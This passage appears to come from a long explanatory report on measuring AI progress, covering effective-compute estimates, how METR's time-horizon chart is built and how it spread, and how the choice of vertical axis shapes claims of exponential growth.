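Better data could explain part of the difference. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argued this from experience, without detailed evidence. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested it by training small models with different combinations of network recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

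Multiplying those figures gives 44. But when Patel and Han measured the two changes together, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Here too, the sum of the OOMs exceeds the measured gain, though the figures may not apply to leading models because the models tested were tiny and the benchmarks easy.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
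| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× | 0.20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1× | none given per year | 0.32 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× | 0.40 |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× | 0.43 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1× to 50× | 0.78 |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.0 |
| MIRI, catching up | no single figure | 16× to 60× | 1.2 to 1.8 |

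Over four years, the lowest of these rates adds 0.8 OOMs and the highest adds about 7. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Even close agreement can be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but points out that two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

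### Whether unhobbling fits the same unit

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner concedes that gains from unhobbling are hard to convert into effective compute, but he argues that they are roughly as large as the gains from hardware. He cites an Epoch AI survey which found that, on many benchmarks, individual techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

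Some of his examples do allow a rough conversion. One is *scaffolding*, software that has a model plan its work, propose several answers and criticise them. With simple scaffolding, GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 on a set of coding problems. On those problems, scaffolding therefore improved GPT-3.5's results by more than switching to plain GPT-4 did.

On a benchmark of real software repairs, scaffolding raised GPT-4's score from about 2% to between 14% and 23%. Converting that gain into effective compute requires knowing how much larger a model without scaffolding would have to be to reach 14%. The comparison includes no such model, and if no model of any size could reach 14% without scaffolding, the multiplier would be infinite.

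The conversion also depends on the task. Training a model on human feedback makes people strongly prefer its answers, but doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting internet text. The same technique could have a multiplier of 100 for one purpose and 1 for another, so no single number describes the improvement.

Longer reasoning is a further difficulty because users pay for it every time they run the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, but note that it also made models much more expensive to run. Effective compute counts only training, so two models can have the same effective compute even if one costs far more per answer.

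The risk of counting unhobbling twice is greater with the newer, higher rates. Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain per year includes gains from training after the base model is finished, and the benchmark studies capture some of those gains too. Anyone who replaces Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs a year with Ho's 1.0 has already included much of unhobbling.

### Why forecasters still use it

Effective compute gives forecasters a common unit for comparing a new data centre with a new training method. A method that cuts the compute needed by two-thirds counts the same as tripling the size of a cluster, and Aschenbrenner values such a gain at tens of billions of dollars. The comparison works best over a short period and near the scale where someone measured the gain.

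Leaving out algorithms would also be a mistake. In an influential forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much effective compute human-level AI would need and arrived at a median date of 2050. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander thinks this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the use of effective compute, the product of software efficiency and training compute, through several later forecasts. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses it to convert OOMs into years of progress: if effective compute grows about tenfold a year, 6 to 16 OOMs of further efficiency gains equal 6 to 16 years.

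Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. They prefer this measure to raw compute because developers never scale up hardware alone. Even the largest training run on Epoch AI's 2026 list used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 1.4 OOMs, so at least 2.6 of the 4 OOMs must come from better methods and data.

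Hardware records can't confirm those 2.6 OOMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares such estimates to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more capital or labour. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress the same way, from the improvement in capability that compute doesn't explain. The result is a reasonable summary of how much AI has improved, but because it comes from that improvement, it isn't independent evidence that effective compute caused the improvement.

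## The METR time-horizon chart: how it is built and how it spread

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has a more direct measure of what models can do than effective compute. It times skilled people on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates, the points lie close to a rising straight line.

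In 2025 and 2026, this chart replaced plots of training compute as the usual evidence that AGI is near. Its vertical axis runs from seconds to hours of human work, which readers can understand without labels comparing AI to animals or schoolchildren. The scale is also based mostly on measurement. METR hired people to do the tasks and recorded how long they took, whereas Aschenbrenner used his own judgment to decide how far above GPT-4 to place an AI researcher.

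### From tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is based on 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, such as repairing faulty input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) or writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A computer scores every answer.

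The human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in the human times affects individual horizons much more than the doubling time.

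Kwa and colleagues then ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

where *t* is the human time, here in minutes. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it is zero when the two are equal. The number *a* is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and *b* is the amount by which each doubling of task length lowers them.

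At the 50% horizon the log-odds is zero, which gives

log₂ *t*₅₀ = *a* / *b*.

At the 80% horizon success is four times as likely as failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so

log₂ *t*₈₀ = (*a* − 1.39) / *b*.

Take an invented model with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷ minutes, or 128 minutes. For the 80% horizon, (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 is about 4.7, and 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26 minutes. A newer model with *a* = 4.8 and the same *b* has a 50% horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, exactly twice as long:

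| Human time for the task | Older model succeeds | Newer model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| 26 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 128 minutes | 50% | 65% |
| 256 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | 23% | 35% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | 8% | 14% |

The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on *b*. It is about five in this example, and Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If every model had the same *b*, the two trend lines would be exactly parallel on a logarithmic chart.

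Finally, METR takes the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon and fits a straight line against release date by least squares. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. METR therefore observed the exponential growth rather than building it into the method.

The slope of the line is also more certain than the height of any point on it. If METR picked tasks that are unusually easy for models, every model's horizon would be too long, and the whole line would move up without tilting much.

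### The results so far

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The updated version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, an increase of about 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

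Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the trend could change and that the results might not carry over to real work, but argued that even a tenfold error in the measurements would not change the forecast much. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at the measured rate it would shift the date by just under two years. Moravec's forecasts depended little on his estimate of the brain's computing power for the same reason.

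Some forecasters soon began using the chart to check their expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025, so progress had sped up, but less than those arguments suggested it might.

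In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 had measured human completion times. In this version, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Most of that apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, because the two estimates cover largely the same models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper without any change in the models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to keep its old estimates for the three earliest models.

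METR then corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, according to a research note by METR (2026).

By then METR was also running out of tasks that models could not complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

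METR's published doubling times range from 207 days down to 89, depending on the tasks and the period:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× | 0.53 |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 0.67 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 0.84 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 1.24 |

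A doubling time of 131 days is 0.84 OOMs a year, more than 1.5 times the rate in the original paper. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to a working month in about fifteen months. Counting from May 2026, that would be the summer of 2027, about a year before the earliest date in Kwa and colleagues' range.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview can't confirm or refute this rate. The increase from 12 hours to 16 is only about 0.4 of a doubling, but the 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and the interval around the 12-hour estimate is very wide.

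The same uncertainty affects forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she concluded that this was much too low, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's figure for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is consistent with both her original forecast and a much higher one.

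METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did less well on work that calls for judgment. METR's researchers found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at evaluation design. METR now rates the best designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier they were clearly below it.

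This matters for the AGI argument because companies improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks, so the chart may show the area where AI is improving fastest. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November report, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

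### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps the chart up to date, explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model could therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour, or run for a whole day and achieve nothing.

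A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches the model's time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is therefore little help in judging whether a model can do a particular job, because the model may well always succeed or always fail at it.

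The people in METR's comparison are also skilled newcomers who know no more about the project than a new employee or a freelance contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A job that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The shorter times are the more relevant comparison for a company that replaces an experienced engineer with a model.

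A long task must also be a single, connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

News stories often omit these distinctions. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that METR had found AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. In the invented example above, the newer model has twice the horizon of the older one, but its success rate rises only from 50% to 65% on a 128-minute task and hardly changes on a one-minute task. A separate question is whether equal steps in horizon are equal steps in ability.

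### How the chart spread

The chart spread mainly as a screenshot. According to *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly reposted it on X, often suggesting that AI would soon replace much of the world's office work. The article quotes the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes the arrival of superhuman AI, considered the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems.

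In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that companies' internal data contradict the METR time-horizon chart, but also says the chart was for years one of the clearest ways to communicate that AI was improving exponentially and would soon surpass people.

Nguyen and Fithian recount that writers have compared the chart to two famous trend lines. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* likened it to Moore's law. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that alerted governments to global warming and helped shape their response. He thought the METR chart could do the same for AI risks.

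Steinhardt's comparison is about the chart's role, and it seems apt because both charts turn a diffuse worry into one rising line. It is weaker as a comparison of evidence. Carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, so another laboratory can measure it and get the same number, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose. The Time Horizon 1.1 update shows how far a new selection of tasks can move that estimate.

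The chart also spread into politics. According to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, it became a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks written for governments. Nguyen and Fithian say the chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the summer of 2026. The chart can't have been the origin of Bengio's concern, because he signed an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, two years before METR published the chart.

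The evidence that the chart influenced investors is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian write only that it has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future returns. An investor would need more than the chart to reach that conclusion, because it contains no prices, and the value of a model that completes a long task half the time depends heavily on the cost of finding and fixing its failures.

On 5 February 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article that described METR's time-horizon chart as the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR recommended the article in its *Progress Report* (2026), calling it "particularly nuanced". A month later the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) made much the same complaint in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, writing that a metric that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision."

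## The choice of vertical axis

On a linear axis, the METR time horizons of leading models curve steeply upward. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks, has risen in a nearly straight line over the same years. Someone who sees only one of these charts will probably conclude that AI progress is exploding or that it is steady, depending on which chart they see. The charts cover many of the same models, so it isn't obvious that "AI capability is growing exponentially" has a definite meaning.

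### Order, intervals and ratios

Psychologists and statisticians classify scales by the comparisons that their numbers support. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because they don't show whether the winner beat the runner-up by a second or by a minute. On an *interval scale*, equal steps mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an example, since going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as from 20°C to 30°C.

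The zero of the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A *ratio scale* is an interval scale with a true zero. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. On it, 10°C is 283 K and 20°C is 293 K, so 20°C is 3.5% hotter.

Exam marks are harder to classify. Suppose Anna answers 75 of 100 chemistry questions correctly and Ben answers 50. Anna has 1.5 times as many right answers, and Ben has twice as many wrong ones. Anna's odds of answering correctly are three to one and Ben's are one to one, so her odds are three times his. All three ratios describe the exam correctly, but none measures how many times better Anna is at chemistry. The marks are a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, but they may be only an ordinal scale for knowledge of chemistry.

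An ordinal scale can't support any claim about the shape of growth. If three models come out a year apart, and all we know is that each is better than the last, any three increasing numbers describe them equally well:

| First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Steady progress |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Doubling every year |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | A leap, then a slowdown |

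An interval scale would be enough to tell whether progress had sped up, but a claim about doubling also needs a true zero. A room that warms from 10°C to 20°C and then to 40°C seems to double in temperature twice, but in Fahrenheit the same readings are 50, 68 and 104, and neither step is a doubling. A logarithmic axis also needs a true zero because it shows equal ratios as equal distances.

Time and training compute are both measured on ratio scales, so it makes sense to say that a time horizon or a compute budget has doubled, but this does not justify saying that capability has doubled.

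### Fitting the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks for the index, with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = *α* × (*C* − *D*).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty should score 27%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. With a steeper slope, scores climb from very low to very high over a narrower range of capability.

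A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 real scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If GPT-4 shares some benchmarks with an older model and others with a newer one, the overlap is enough to put all three on one scale.

The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an early benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times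 GPT-4's on the first scale but about 1.2 times on the second, so neither ratio measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

Epoch AI claims that the intervals are meaningful. In its guide to the index, it describes the scale as linear and says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This claim depends on the logistic curve, under which going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark takes about as much extra capability as going from 88% to 98% (2.0 and 1.9 units, if the slope is 1).

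The paper also fits another curve, on which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%. On that curve, the second gain takes only about a quarter as much capability as the first. The two curves fit the data almost equally well (*R*² of 0.864 and 0.868), so the benchmark scores can't determine which intervals are equal.

The choice of curve probably has little effect on the overall trend, because most models score in the middle range on at least some benchmarks. Replacing each model's score with its rank, from worst to best, also gives nearly the same trend. But a company can make the top rank rise faster by releasing small upgrades more often, so a chart that looks the same when drawn with ranks is weak evidence of steady progress.

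The method also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. This is doubtful because designers base a benchmark's difficulty on what models can do at the time. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, says it mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. The apparent speed of progress can therefore depend partly on which tests people choose to write, which is one proposed explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024.

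### One trend, two shapes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compares its capability scores with METR's horizons. It fits a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, and checks the line on the rest. The line accounts for 85% of the variation, and converts one measure into the other:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

The capability of leading models had been rising by 0.55 units a year. Suppose a developer starts at GPT-4's level and improves at exactly that rate:

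| Year | Capability score | Equivalent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours |

The capability score makes a straight line on a linear axis, while the horizon makes an exponential curve because it grows 7.6-fold every year. Each horizon in the table is calculated from the capability score with a formula, so the curve adds no evidence of acceleration. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the same conversion, five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the METR horizon when the index was launched.

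Some critics of both charts point out that the exponential in METR's own data also becomes roughly a straight line if the vertical axis shows the share of tasks each model completes instead of its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in that share.

A hypothetical test has 17 tasks. The first takes a person one second, and each later task takes twice as long as the one before, up to about 18 hours for the last. If a model can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, its score rises by one task, or 5.9 percentage points, each time that length doubles. A model that goes from 20% to 80% can complete tasks about a thousand times as long as before, although the rise in its score looks like ordinary improvement.

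This doesn't make METR's result circular, because METR measured the human times separately and models could have failed short tasks as often as long ones. The data show that better models complete much longer tasks, but not whether the right description of that improvement is a tenfold gain or 20 extra percentage points.

### Taking the horizon literally

The critics also argue that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than everything before it, including the invention of the computer, neural networks, language models and reasoning models. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. Cotra notes that the two releases were only two and a half months apart.

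Both estimates are very uncertain, but the problem doesn't depend on this pair. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 137, so the step between them would be more than 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This happens with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined.

Applying a fixed discount to METR's time horizons doesn't remove the absurd result that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than all earlier progress. A common defence is that the numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since METR's tasks are tidier than real work and a 50% success rate is low. But if true capability is one-tenth of the measured horizon, the step shrinks to 42.6 and all earlier progress shrinks to 29.3, so the step is still larger. Avoiding this result requires a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one, on which growth is no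 longer exponential.

The literal reading does appear in academic work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fits a doubling time of about seven months to METR's horizons at an 80% success rate. It concludes that AI systems are becoming more than three times as capable each year, and that by 2030 they will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

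Those two multiples imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. The same article reports scores from a framework that tests models on ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. By that measure, GPT-5 is about twice as capable.

The conversion formula makes the forecast sound much less dramatic. A 5,000-fold increase in horizon corresponds to 2.3 units of capability, a little over twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. (The formula uses 50% horizons, but the 80% trend is nearly parallel.) That would still be a great deal of progress, but most readers can roughly imagine it, which is hard with "5,000 times".

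O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. This caution is sensible, but it is separate from the choice of vertical axis. Even if the trend held for all real work, it would show only that models could complete tasks 5,000 times as long.

### Human time and difficulty

If time horizons rise exponentially while test scores rise steadily, the cause may lie in how long tasks take people. The critics suggest that human completion time itself grows exponentially with difficulty:

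log (time) = difficulty of the task − ability of the person

Each extra unit of difficulty then multiplies the time a person needs, and each extra unit of ability divides it. Combination locks are a simple example. Someone who tries one combination a second needs up to 17 minutes for a lock with three digits, 2.8 hours for four and 28 hours for five. If a machine learns to handle one more digit each year, its time horizon grows tenfold each year, and both descriptions of its progress are true.

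Real tasks seem to behave similarly. When psychologists time people on test questions, they often find that ability and difficulty multiply the time needed rather than add to it. METR's contractors took many times as long as its maintainers to make the same repairs, but few people would say the maintainers were many times as able.

Whether a task counts as a "two-hour task" therefore depends partly on whom METR timed. According to ErnestScribbler, a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

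The formula fits the data equally well if we treat the left-hand side as the real quantity. Perhaps ability grows exponentially and our intuitions compress it, much as our ears compress loudness. If so, the same must be true of people. A child might start with sums that take a minute and grow up to be a mathematician who solves problems that take a year of work, or about 120,000 minutes. On this scale, her ability has grown by five orders of magnitude (OOMs). A machine 100 times as capable as the child would be only two OOMs above her starting point, so a machine "100 times better than a person" might still be far from the best human work.

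### When a factor of ten is not always the same step

All of this assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 models.

In METR's formula they replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never fall:

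log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the human time, *a* is the model's ability, *b* is the same for every model, and *f* is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were exactly right, *f* would be a straight line.

The curve of task difficulty against task length was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks at the two ends of that stretch were almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same height on METR's chart.

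Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. The spline's predictions were better on average than the straight line's on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the correction changes the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones.

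They don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal steps in what models can do. They also warn that nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond 30 hours, about the length of METR's longest tasks at the time. If the curve has another flat stretch there, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models, whereas if it is steep, real improvement could barely lengthen them.

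They plotted each model's ability, the number *a* in the formula, after shifting and stretching it to fit METR's axis. Surprisingly, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own spline did. METR's chart may therefore show a general ability to complete its tasks, with hours and minutes as approximate labels.

That ability does have equal intervals in one sense. Because *b* is the same for every model, each extra unit of *a* multiplies the odds of success on any task by the same amount. Chess ratings are similar, in that a fixed lead in points always means the same odds of winning. The most defensible version of the exponential claim is therefore that a leading model's odds of completing a given METR task are multiplied by a roughly constant factor each year. But these are odds of passing a test, like Anna's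 three to one in chemistry, and they don't measure how much more able the model is in general.

### Prediction error and sudden jumps

Scaling laws seem to avoid the problem, because prediction error is a precise quantity that falls smoothly as compute grows. The usual measure is *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave the word that came next. If the loss falls by 0.1, the model gives the correct word about 10.5% more probability on a typical prediction.

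Researchers commonly report a language model's error as either the loss or the *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and can be thought of as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing from. When the loss falls in equal steps from 3 to 2 to 1, perplexity falls from 20 to 7.4 to 2.7.

Neither number measures usefulness. Correctly predicting a comma lowers the average error, just as correctly predicting the answer to a physics problem does, but users care much more about the physics answer. Forecasters can therefore use a smooth scaling law to project how well the next model will predict text, but not what people will be able to do with it.

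An earlier dispute over *emergent abilities* showed how much depends on the measure. Researchers had reported that some skills were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring often created the jump. Arithmetic was one of their examples. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, that the model gets each digit right independently, and that an answer counts only if all ten are correct:

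| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When only a fully correct sum counts, the model seems unable to add as its per-digit accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, then seems to acquire the skill suddenly as accuracy rises from 80% to 99%. Scoring each digit separately makes the same progress look gradual. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites later work by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that the predictability of benchmark results also depends on the metric.

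Scoring only whole answers can make a model's steady improvement look like a jump, but the jump is still real for the person using it. A bank can't use a total with nine of its ten digits correct, so scoring the whole answer is the appropriate way to measure the model's value to the bank. The right axis depends on what a forecaster wants to predict.

### Task time as an economic measure

The best reply to the critics is that time horizons were meant to give benchmark results a real-world meaning, not to measure intelligence. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) opens with the complaint that benchmark scores lack a clear real-world meaning, and proposes measuring models by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. Employers pay for labour by the hour. If a model that could do one-hour jobs can now do two-hour jobs, the work it can replace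 has doubled in length, whether or not its intelligence has changed.

This is a good reason to prefer hours to an abstract index, and hours have the true zero that the ECI lacks. But the economic value of a horizon doesn't have to grow in proportion to it. A firm might have 1,000 hours of work in one-hour tasks, another 1,000 in two-hour tasks, another 1,000 in four-hour tasks and so on. If it gives a model every task up to the model's horizon, the model takes over another 1,000 hours each time the horizon doubles, so the work it replaces grows linearly while the horizon grows exponentially. If most of the firm's work were in month-long projects instead, the model would replace very little of it for years and then a great deal at once.

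METR also cautions in its note that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix. Some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job takes, and METR's researcher writes that he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

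The choice of task matters as much as the choice of unit. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. AI's time horizon on a single date can therefore differ by up to two OOMs depending on the kind of work.

An argument for imminent AGI also needs to specify which point on the axis counts as AGI. Forecasters often choose a horizon of one working month, but a system that could do anything a person can do would arguably have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, which a straight line on a logarithmic chart never reaches. METR's note calls this a good argument for expecting horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially, but points out that much then depends on a guess about the scale. In the AI Futures Project's model, a different assumption about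 how much harder each doubling is than the last can by itself move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

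## Noise: what the straight line smooths away

The points on an AI trend chart are estimates, and some of them are very rough. An error of a factor of two is 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which takes up only 3% of the height of a chart that covers ten OOMs. Forecasters usually want a date, so it helps to convert the error into time:

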